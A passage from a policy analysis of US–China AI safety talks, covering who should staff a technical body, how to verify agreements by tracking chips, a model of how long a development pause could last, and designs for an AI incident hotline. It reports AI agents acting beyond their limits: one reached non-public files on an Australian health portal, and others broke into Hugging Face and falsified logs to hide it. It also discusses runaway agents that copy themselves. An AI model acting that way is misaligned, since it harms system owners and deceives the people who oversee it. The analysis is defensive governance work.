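The Chinese account did not go as far. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi had called for joint efforts to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. China's Foreign Ministry said much the same and did not mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement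 released after the talks included the military understanding. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding covers much more but rests on what one American official said on television, so either government could later deny having agreed to it.

### After Shenzhen

China's Commerce Ministry said the new chip rules broke understandings between the two presidents. Beijing nevertheless made a conciliatory move on 24 November by extending a pause on its own export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* described China as keeping its options open until the presidents meet again.

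The two governments seem able to quarrel over chips and still keep their AI dialogue, as supporters of a technical body would hope. But the evidence is weak, because the dialogue had little work for Beijing to interrupt and Beijing had other reasons for restraint, including a tariff truce that runs until 10 January 2027.

Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may have to settle the future of that truce, Reuters reported. On 4 December He Lifeng told Ian Bremmer, head of the consultancy Eurasia Group, that the two countries would keep using their trade consultations to resolve differences. *Хъ Лифън се срещна с президента на „Евразия Груп“ Иън Бремър*, a report of the meeting in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, includes no remark by him about AI. By then neither government appeared to have announced a meeting of specialists. It is unclear whether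 they count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange they had promised for November.

### Is this a technical body?

The dialogue does not yet pass any of the three tests for a technical-only body. Its known leaders are a treasury secretary and a vice premier who also negotiate tariffs. Neither government has published a mandate that limits the agenda to questions that evidence could settle. Nobody has said what authority the delegates have to make decisions, although the phrase "exchange views" suggests they have none.

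The two sides would have to agree to exclude a subject from the talks. The United States treats chip controls as a separate matter, but China's Commerce Ministry has said that they breach what the presidents agreed. The same ministers handle trade and AI, so either side could easily raise chips in a conversation about safety. Bessent and He, who lead the talks, have direct access to the presidents, which the Geneva delegations lacked, but the people with technical expertise still lack the authority to make decisions.

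Some Chinese scholars have proposed something closer to a technical body than their government has. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggests exchanges on how to evaluate safety, shared terminology, a way to communicate about incidents, and joint or parallel exercises on imagined accidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai would limit talks to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems and AI in nuclear command. She insists on reciprocity, and says China would not accept a passive role in risk assessments that the United States had defined alone. Neither scholar speaks for the Chinese government, but their proposals suggest that it could find people willing to staff a narrow technical body.

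Many specialists already work together unofficially. Bucknall and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do, and that China has been the most common foreign partner for American AI safety researchers since 2017. These researchers can compare methods, but they cannot make commitments on a government's behalf or see its secret test results.

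### Which risks can experts separate from the rivalry?

A risk is separable if experts can establish the facts needed to reduce it without revealing how strong their own side is. The table applies this test to four risks raised in the talks or in the debate around them.

| Risk | Facts that experts could establish | Answers that would reveal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons help for non-state actors | Whether a model gives a beginner useful help; how easily a user can remove its safeguards | Which steps the testers ask about, because good questions draw on secret knowledge of weapons |
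| Runaway agents | When an agent escaped, which computers it reached and how to recognise and stop it | How capable the agent was, what its developer built it to do and which software flaws it used |
| Cyber capability | Whether a model can break into a particular test network | The test score itself |
| Military use | How often a system mistakes its target; when a person has to approve an attack | How fast a force can act and what it would leave to machines in a war |

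The American and Chinese governments have similar interests in preventing AI models from helping terrorists, because a pathogen made with either country's models could kill people in both. Each government could test its own companies' models with secret questions and tell the other only whether a model had given more help than a textbook would. This would keep the questions secret, but each side would have to trust the other's summary.

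The remedy is harder to separate from politics. Bessent wants to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That would mean restricting models that anyone can download, which Beijing would probably resist for the sake of its companies. Cai warned that AI security should not become an excuse for treating open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange as threats. Experts could therefore agree on how dangerous a downloadable model is and still have to let their governments decide whether to restrict it.

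Runaway agents are the easiest risk to handle as a technical matter. A program that copies itself across the internet can harm its own country as well as others, and Xiao has warned that a government might mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank in Beijing, wrote in May that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial emergencies. In the first hours, the other country mainly needs to know which machines the agent is using, how to recognise it and how to block it, none of which reveals how the developer built it.

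Two details are harder to share. If the agent broke in through an unknown software flaw, a warning about the flaw helps the rival repair its own computers, but also lets it attack anyone who has not yet repaired theirs. The developer's records would be the best proof that the escape was an accident, but they would also show what the agent had been doing and perhaps how the company trains its models. A government probably could not give a convincing account without revealing some of this.

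Cyber capability is the hardest to separate from military matters because the safety tests and the military tests are nearly the same. Singer wrote in May that models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found weaknesses that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be as capable. If Washington reported that a new model could break into most bank networks, Beijing would learn what American hackers might be able to do. A reassuring report might be false, since a government could want to hide such an ability until it used it.

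One part of the cyber problem may be manageable. American and Chinese companies use much of the same software, and each government could promise to report the flaws its models find to the people who maintain it. Both countries would be safer, but each would give up a way into the other's networks. Engineers can explain how many flaws there are and how long repairs take, but political leaders would have to decide whether the added security is worth losing that access. Bessent's remark that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is an American lead suggests that his government does not see cyber risk mainly as a shared danger.

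Experts could at least set out what Bessent's phrase might mean for military use. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Engineers could add how long a person would need to check a machine's recommendation and how often people in tests simply accept it. But the choice between these meanings affects how fast an army can fight. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before their enemies. In September the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. A rule requiring a person to approve every strike would slow both armed forces, and the country that relied more on speed would lose more.

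Outsiders cannot tell whether a person approved a strike, because satellite images show only the damage. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how it would monitor compliance.

Experts could still do some work on military AI without discussing real plans. Liao thinks there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war. The exercises that Xiao proposes could supply them, using invented countries and weapons. For example, officers from both sides could work out what happens when two automated warning systems react to each other, without either side having to describe its own system.

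### How AI differs from nuclear testing

The scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 had to judge explosions that governments had set off, and the Soviet delegation could check with Moscow. Most of the advanced AI models that concern Washington and Beijing belong to companies, so an official delegate may not know the facts his counterpart asks about, or may not have permission to reveal them. An American official, for example, might have to ask a company's lawyers.

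Private ownership also helps because companies have already published some of what a joint body would want to compare. Bucknall and colleagues report that several leading developers have written frameworks for identifying and managing extreme risks, and that 13 more agreed to do so. A think tank under China's industry ministry has published safety commitments that several leading Chinese developers signed.

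The physics of an underground explosion also did not change between 1958 and 1996, so the seismologists in the Group of Scientific Experts had two decades to improve their network. Singer points out that an AI model can change even after its release, because its developer updates it and users discover new abilities. Delegates who spent a year agreeing on a test might find that it no longer measured what they were worried about.

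The 1959 delegates could not agree on how much ground motion a small explosion would cause, but they agreed that they wanted to know its yield in kilotons. AI has no equivalent unit of danger. Singer describes the AI tests in both countries as new, complicated and mostly not standardised. A single score would hide important differences between abilities, since a model may be excellent at finding software flaws and useless at biology.

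Inspectors could also detect forbidden weapons by physical signs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, although the INF Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Researchers have no comparable instrument that shows whether an AI system will cause harm. Some study the inner workings of neural networks, the mathematical structures on which such systems run, but their methods do not yet give evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

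The hardware needed for AI might give inspectors something physical to check. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in large data centres, and these are easier to find and count than software.

### What a government could check now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, sets out a plan for checking compliance that relies on those chips. It draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country used its declared computing power as it said, and that it had not hidden any data centres or large collections of chips. Baker and colleagues found six methods that could help with both tasks.

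| Method | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Each chip keeps a record of its work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; the chip's supplier may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined read the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs more development; the strongest versions require new hardware |
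| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors repeat part of the declared work on a trusted computer and check that the total fits the power used | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in private | Could start soon; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Could start soon; some people lie well |
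| Intelligence agencies | Each country uses its own spies and intercepted messages | Already possible; outsiders find the results hard to confirm |

The three methods that need the least preparation depend on people, and a joint body would find them awkward to use. An engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret data centre in his own country could go to prison, so Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. Intelligence agencies already work without a joint body. For now, governments would check AI agreements mostly with their own sources, much as Washington checked the arms agreements of 1972, but what they were looking for would be harder to see than a missile silo.

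The plan also covers only some of the risks. It applies to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so it could detect a company that secretly trained a very powerful model. It would not detect a criminal who adapts an existing model on a few machines, or most incidents involving a single agent. Baker and colleagues distinguish compliance from safety. Inspectors might confirm that a model scored below an agreed limit on a test, but someone would still have to show that the limit kept people safe.

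*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies further obstacles. Better algorithms let developers get the same result with fewer chips, so a limit on chip numbers becomes less strict each year. Developers are also learning to spread training across several sites, which makes a large project look like several small ones. Inspectors may struggle to tell what a group of chips is doing if the owner wants to deceive them. The study therefore recommends starting early on work with long lead times, such as building data centres that both sides trust and tracking existing chips and their supply chain.

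Tracking chips would take a technical body back into the export-control dispute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from data centres it rents abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. An honest register of China's chips would help safety inspectors, but it would also reveal a strategic secret by showing Washington how well its export controls were working and where the gaps were.

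Experts could make more progress on checking claims about individual models. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint work on verifiable audits, which let someone else confirm that a company has accurately reported a test result. Such audits would help with weapons-related tests of models, where each government would otherwise have to trust the other's summary. Related methods might show whether a developer trained a model on a particular set of data. Mathematical proofs that a whole system is safe are much further off, because existing methods cannot handle large language models.

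### An agreement with a clock

Verification matters most if the two countries ever agree to limits. The present dialogue includes no limits, but some researchers have proposed that both countries temporarily pause development of the most advanced models. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long such a pause could last if each side feared that the other was secretly continuing.

In Gan's model the leading country stays where it is and the follower catches up in two ways:

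Follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

The second term represents ideas that spread from the leader, and δ is the share of the gap that these ideas close each month, about 11%. As the gap shrinks, the follower has less to learn from the leader and relies more on its own research. A follower that starts six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

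During the pause, both countries keep buying chips, although they are not supposed to use them to advance. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that begins two years into the pause would have four times the research capacity of one that began on the first day, and would catch up in less than six months. So the longer the pause lasts, the less time the other side has to notice and respond, and the more it has to spend on monitoring to make cheating unattractive, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

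| Case | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do verified safety research during the pause | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement fails from the start |

Gan presents these numbers as illustrative because they depend on assumptions about how far apart the countries are, how fast computing power grows and how much each government values the agreement. The pattern is more useful than the dates. The follower catches up sooner when the two countries are more alike. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

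Gan counts only the money and effort spent on monitoring. Inspectors may also learn secrets, and a government that fears this will value the agreement less, so a real pause might be shorter than the one in Gan's model. A government might accept some of that risk if it feared an AI disaster more than Gan assumes.

Specialists could work on cheaper and less revealing ways to monitor chips before either government decides whether it wants a pause. Seismologists did similar work on monitoring nuclear tests for 18 years before the negotiations on a complete test ban. But part of the work on chips concerns their design, so American engineers could not share all of it with China without handing over technology that Washington's export controls are meant to protect.

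## How a mandate is written

Specialists cannot start on chip monitoring or any other work until someone writes down what they may do. The AI dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September still have no published rules. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told AFP that what matters is whether the text defines an incident and specifies who sits at each end of the channel, according to The Straits Times.

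The drafters face several other choices, each with drawbacks. Governments have made most of these choices before, when setting up commissions on missiles, warships and rivers.

### What to leave out

Bessent left chip export controls out of the AI incident alert system he proposed to China in New York, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Leaving a subject out of a mandate stops it from taking over meetings but gives the side with a grievance about it less reason to attend.

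Before the 2024 Geneva talks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, doubted that grievances could be kept out of the talks entirely. CNAS expected that China would want to complain about export controls, and the United States about the use of AI to violate human rights in China. Its paper *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) therefore recommended that the two delegations get through these complaints quickly and move on to subjects where their interests meet.

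A mandate could give each delegation ten minutes at the start of a session to state any complaint, with no reply from the other side and no entry in the joint record. A total ban on complaints would give either side an excuse to walk out when the other mentions chips.

Some designs also exclude certain kinds of incident. After the May 2026 summit, Karson and Koh published *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They provisionally recommend that the channel carry technical facts about shared dangers, such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by criminals. Clearly hostile acts by a state and arguments about who was responsible would go elsewhere.

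However, an official who receives a warning in the first hour will often not know whether a state was behind the incident. A rule would be easier to apply if it let either side open a case on immediately visible facts, such as a program entering a computer without permission. The specialists could then hand the case over if they found signs of a deliberate act.

Drafters also need to check that they have not ruled out discussion of the remedy, as the Americans did in 1958 when they kept limits on forces out of the surprise attack conference.

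### Who speaks, and who may decide

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department host the American end of the channel, with technical support from CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests models. Their example is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a State Department office that exchanges arms control notices with Moscow. A diplomat directs it and a senior military officer is the deputy, a post that CAISI could fill in an AI centre. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which oversees security assessments of models before release, or the Cyberspace Administration could lead.

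A diplomat who chairs the body can reach a minister and knows which phrases will start a quarrel, but may describe a software fault inaccurately. An engineer in that role understands the fault but may reveal too much about it, and usually has no authority to promise that a company will fix it.

Beijing has a more obvious office than Washington for handling AI. China's Foreign Ministry assigns the subject to its arms control department, while the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

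So far finance and trade officials have done the work instead. In May, Vice Finance Minister Liao Min was helping to set up the talks, and Washington was waiting for Beijing to name a counterpart for Bessent, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*. By the September summit the channel was an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, with no standing technical body, according to Yang's *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026).

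A mandate can name posts instead of people and require each side to staff a duty desk at all hours. Two ministers who know each other can settle a problem quickly, but they will eventually leave office, and they are not on duty all night. With a duty desk in place, the duty staff would call the ministers for political decisions.

Company engineers often know the most about an accident. Singer (2026) wants the two governments to draw on the engineers' expertise while remembering that the companies have interests of their own. One way is to let the engineers advise a delegation without being members of it. A company that has just lost control of an agent has a reason to describe the event as minor, so a government tester should check the company's account before that account goes abroad.

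The drafters must also decide whether the body can bind anyone. Karson and Koh want the channel to be voluntary, and they use the word "notification" because "reporting" sounds like regulation. Governments will sign a voluntary arrangement more readily, but a government that stays silent about an accident breaks no promise.

The United States and the Soviet Union went further in the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, agreeing to tell each other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and start a war. A mandate for AI could combine the two approaches by requiring the two sides to report a short list of events and leaving everything else voluntary. The specialists could decide on forms and procedures themselves, as the Standing Consultative Commission did, while the two governments would decide on changes to the list.

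### Records and secrets

Privacy probably made it easier for the Soviets to admit to the Standing Consultative Commission that they had missed a deadline. But secrecy can also hide that nothing happened, and without a written record each government can later give its own version. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI already has this weakness.

Both problems have a partial solution. The two delegations can sign a private record at the end of each session, and the governments can publish the mandate, the meeting dates and the number of notices. Legislators could then see whether anyone used the channel. Separate counts for each country might embarrass the more honest government, since a side that reports every accident would appear to have more of them. Publishing only a joint total would reduce this problem.

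Karson and Koh recommend that notices follow a standard template based on existing work, such as the reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, or the public AI Incident Database. An official filling in set fields is less likely to reveal something by accident than one writing a letter. A template also gives both sides the same definition of terms such as "contained".

The mandate can also require the recipient to use a notice only to find and stop the program, and not to pass the notice on. Nobody could check this, so a sender would have to assume that the other side's hackers might read the notice. A stricter rule would omit any software flaw that the maintainers have not yet fixed, although this would leave the recipient open to the same attack for a few more days.

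### Keeping the line in use

In 1962 the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent cables by telegraph messenger. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline the next year.

The United States and China already have direct lines, including a hotline between the capitals from 1998 and a military telephone link from 2008. Calls on the military link need 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh. Chinese officials did not answer calls on the hotline after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after the collision near Hainan in 2001.

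A body that meets only on request avoids wasted trips and gives an angry government no session to cancel. But its members may not know each other when they are needed, since years can pass between meetings. The INF Treaty's commission once went 13 years without one. Regular sessions solve that problem but create an occasion for speeches and protests. The best arrangement is probably a duty desk staffed around the clock, plus a technical meeting two or three times a year. Karson and Koh also want the desks to exchange routine messages between emergencies, so that neither side's first call is about a disaster.

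Xiao Qian of Tsinghua regrets that the governments went more than two years without any official exchange, and finds the gap remarkable given the speed of AI's progress and the growing number of incidents (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Setting a date for the next meeting in the mandate would at least make a gap visible.

Drafters can also add a crisis clause, which might bar either side from closing the desk over an unrelated dispute, require a cancelled meeting to take place within 60 days, and require a government to give six months' notice before leaving. The clause would not compel attendance. India stopped attending the Indus commission despite a treaty that requires yearly meetings, and Russia stayed away from New START's commission. The clause would mainly help officials at home who want to keep attending, much as a Pentagon lawyer won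 the argument for attending the 1980 naval review by explaining the consequences of staying away.

It also helps to keep the technical desk separate from events that leaders may want to cancel. If the same ministers handle tariffs, summits and accident warnings, a government that refuses to meet in order to show its anger also interrupts work on accident warnings.

Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because they think military lines are more vulnerable to political shocks. The evidence is mixed, since the hotline that went unanswered in 1999 and 2001 linked the two capitals, not their armed forces. Military lines have also been useful. In 2020 American officials learned that China feared a surprise attack before the presidential election. Ruhl writes that General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly assured his Chinese counterpart that none was coming.

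### Passing questions upward

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University described a difficulty in the Chinese system that no technical template can fix. According to AsiaOne, she wrote that nobody wants to communicate with the Americans until top leaders have agreed on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023.

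The mandate can work around some of this by having leaders approve a few replies in advance. AsiaOne reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed three messages that a government could send over a hotline when its AI did something strange: it was an accident, nobody had authorised it, or the matter was under investigation. The third is the most useful for a junior officer because it commits his government to nothing, so he could send it within an hour while his superiors decided what to say next. Leaders would still have to trust officers to choose from the list.

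A route for referring disputes upward also needs a time limit. Without one, specialists who disagree can go on meeting, as the Soviet and American delegates did while the Soviet Union built the Krasnoyarsk radar. If the limit is too short, a minister will have to take a position before he has the facts and may then feel obliged to defend it. For most cases, a limit of about a week would allow time to compare records. The most dangerous cases would need an immediate call.

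The mandate should also say who decides whether a question is technical. India and Pakistan have argued for years about whether the Ratle dispute belonged with an engineer or a court. Under one simple rule, if either side says a question has become political, it would go to the two countries' leaders while the specialists keep working on the facts. A government could misuse this rule to end an awkward inquiry, but then its leaders would have to answer the question themselves.

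### Designs for an AI incident channel

The published designs would all give Washington and Beijing a way to warn each other quickly, but they differ on what should trigger a warning. An accident in Australia can be used to compare them. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal, which VOA describes as a health data portal. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

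| Design | Line and contacts | Event that triggers a message | Australian case covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhl, 2024 | A new hotline, or AI added to the existing ones | Accidents with civilian or military AI | Probably |
| Karson and Koh, 2026 | A new civilian channel between foreign ministries and AI agencies | A failure or misuse of AI that endangers life or property and needs an urgent large-scale response | Probably not |
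| Jiang, in AsiaOne | A military hotline | An unusual AI operation that the other side might take for an attack | Doubtful, because the portal was civilian |

Ruhl, who manages a fund for work on global catastrophic risks, proposed the broadest design soon after the Geneva talks. He suggested that, besides reporting accidents, each country might give notice of major AI training runs and new military systems that use AI, just as the 1971 agreement covered planned missile launches. At the time, an executive order that Trump later revoked required American companies to tell their own government about large training runs. Advance notice would be harder to obtain than an accident warning, because a competitor would learn from it when a more powerful model is coming.

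Karson and Koh define an incident more narrowly, excluding slow problems such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. A narrow definition keeps the desk from receiving too many reports of minor faults, but it could also exclude a program that copies private files from a government computer, since that may endanger nobody's life. The regular non-emergency exchanges they suggest could still cover such a case if the two sides agreed to discuss smaller accidents there.

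Jiang's hotline proposal comes from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. He fears that one country's defensive AI might react automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. His American co-author, Melanie Sisson, argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals.

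The American proposal of September apparently fell between these designs. It could have covered rogue AI anywhere in the world and any action by an autonomous system that the other side might mistake for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. An incident had to rise to the level of national security, and officials could reasonably disagree about whether one involving files on a health portal did.

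Other American proposals are less detailed. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that works on crisis communication, stresses contact before any emergency, as Kelly and colleagues do. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe preparatory talks in Shanghai and Beijing to test frameworks and look for common ground on loss of control. They told people in both cities that working together on dangers neither country can manage alone is not a concession. During an earlier research fellowship, Lucy Luo, a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, studied whether a US–China AI hotline was feasible.

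The threshold is the least settled part of a mandate. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), the 1963 hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, and AI has no such shared definition. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists a way to define urgent safety concerns as a possible result of the dialogue.

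Experts quoted by VOA would set different triggers for a message. Paul Triolo's likely trigger, an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, would have covered the Australian case. Kyle Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and that focus would probably have excluded the Australian case. Triolo's trigger would produce more messages, some of them trivial. But it is better for a first message because an official can recognise unauthorised access within minutes, while the amount of harm may take weeks to calculate. The harm can determine who deals with the incident afterwards.

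### The rule that makes companies report

Triolo told VOA that before an incident channel can work, both countries need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and must then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Karson and Koh agree that these systems are underdeveloped, but think waiting for them to mature could take too long.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has tried to do both. Her October plan includes a secure line to Beijing, reporting of serious failures, independent audits before release and protection for employees who raise safety concerns, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. Employee protection matters to an incident channel because staff may disagree with a company's decision that an accident is too small to report.

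In late September, the leaders of Australia and other countries called for governments to report serious AI incidents to one another, The Tribune reports. Neither the United States nor China signed the call.

A warning can be late because the company does not notice the accident, because it notices but does not tell its government, or because its government does not tell the other country. A bilateral mandate controls only the last of these delays, and a domestic rule controls the second. Neither helps if the company is not monitoring its agents well enough to notice the accident.

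The reporting duty should fall on whoever runs the agent. According to Yang, Chinese models now handle most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models, and American firms use them too. If a Chinese-built model goes wrong while an American firm is running it, the firm has the records and can switch the model off, but the builder may not know that anything happened.

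### The Australian case replayed between Washington and Beijing

In the following illustration, the intrusion on 18 June and the 84-day delay are real, but the Chinese portal, the mandate and everything officials do are invented.

Suppose an American company's agent had reached non-public files on a Chinese government health portal instead, and the two governments had already agreed to these rules:

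1. Either side opens a case when an AI agent enters a government or critical computer system in the other country without permission, whatever the cause.
2. A company that runs such an agent tells its own government within 24 hours of learning of the intrusion.
3. That government sends a first notice to the other within the next 24 hours, even if it is incomplete.
4. The notice gives the time, the computers involved, ways to recognise the agent and whether it has stopped. It also describes the event as accidental, unauthorised or under investigation.
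5. The duty officer who receives it acknowledges it within two hours, without asking superiors.
6. Specialists give both governments a joint list of agreed and disputed facts seven days after the first notice.
7. Either side can refer a question to political leaders at any time, and the specialists continue their work.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 June | The agent reaches the files |
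| 2 | 20 June | The company's engineers notice and stop it |
| 3 | 21 June | The company tells CAISI |
| 4 | 22 June | The American desk notifies Beijing, and the Chinese desk acknowledges |
| 5–10 | 23–28 June | Specialists compare records |
| 11 | 29 June | Both governments receive the list of facts |
| 84 | 10 September | The day Canberra learned of the real intrusion |

Beijing hears after four days, but that result depends heavily on the invented date of 20 June. If the engineers had noticed only on day 80, the notice could have arrived on day 82, and the rules would have saved two days.

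Chinese officials might also notice the agent first. They could use the channel to ask whether an American company was running it. Washington would then need a way to find out quickly, but CAISI could not force a company to search its records. Asking might reveal to American intelligence what Chinese security officers can detect, so Beijing might prefer to investigate alone for a while.

Rule 3 gives a government 24 hours to send its first notice. If an accident happened in the other direction, with a Chinese agent entering an American portal, the Cyberspace Administration might know the facts on the first day, but Freeman's account suggests that officials would wait for the leadership before sending anything. The rule would work only if leaders in Beijing had approved such notices in advance.

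### What specialists could establish

The specialists could work out how the agent got in, when it entered and left, and which files it opened or copied. They could tell the portal's managers which other computers to check. They could also learn what task the company had given the agent and whether its instructions mentioned the portal.

They should not rely on the company's records alone. VOA reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The portal's logs and network operators' records would be separate sources, so a time or address that appeared in all of them would be much more convincing than the company's word.

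Even a complete set of records would not prove that the intrusion was an accident, since a government that had ordered it could also blame a malfunction. Some parts of a notice are more persuasive than others, though. If Washington tells Beijing exactly how to recognise and block the agent, Beijing can remove it from every computer it has reached, which a government running a secret operation would be reluctant to allow while the operation was under way. The same information would be much weaker evidence if it came after the agent had copied the files.

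### When leaders take over

The question of intent passes to political leaders as soon as either side seriously asks whether the other government was involved. The specialists could report that they had found no order to enter the portal, but not whether an intelligence agency had given one outside the company's records or had kept a copy of the files after the accident. A president can give an assurance on both points, and the rival leader has to decide whether to believe it.

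Some cases should reach leaders before anyone has established the facts. Sisson told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. In the illustration, files on a health portal could wait for the specialists' list on 29 June. If the agent had also entered the system controlling a missile base's power supply, the American desk should have called the White House immediately, and the first message to Beijing should have come from someone who could speak for the president.

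Blame can usually wait until the facts are available. Specialists can say that the company gave the agent access to the internet during a test and that nobody was watching its connections. Whether that was careless depends on a standard of care, and the two governments have not agreed on one. Ministers and courts would therefore decide on compensation, an apology or the punishment of an executive.

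Leaders also decide how to respond. Beijing might accept an explanation in private, protest in public, restrict the American company or retaliate against its computers. The specialists can tell leaders whether the agent has stopped and whether blocking a particular network would cut off a hospital. They should also say how confident they are in each finding, because a minister may take "we found no evidence of an order" to mean "there was no order".

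The same facts can lead to different decisions depending on relations between the two states at the time. On 29 June Chinese leaders preparing to meet Trump might accept a deletion of the files and a promise of better monitoring. If the list had arrived a week after a new round of chip restrictions, they might have published it as proof of American recklessness, and Washington would have hesitated before sending the next notice.
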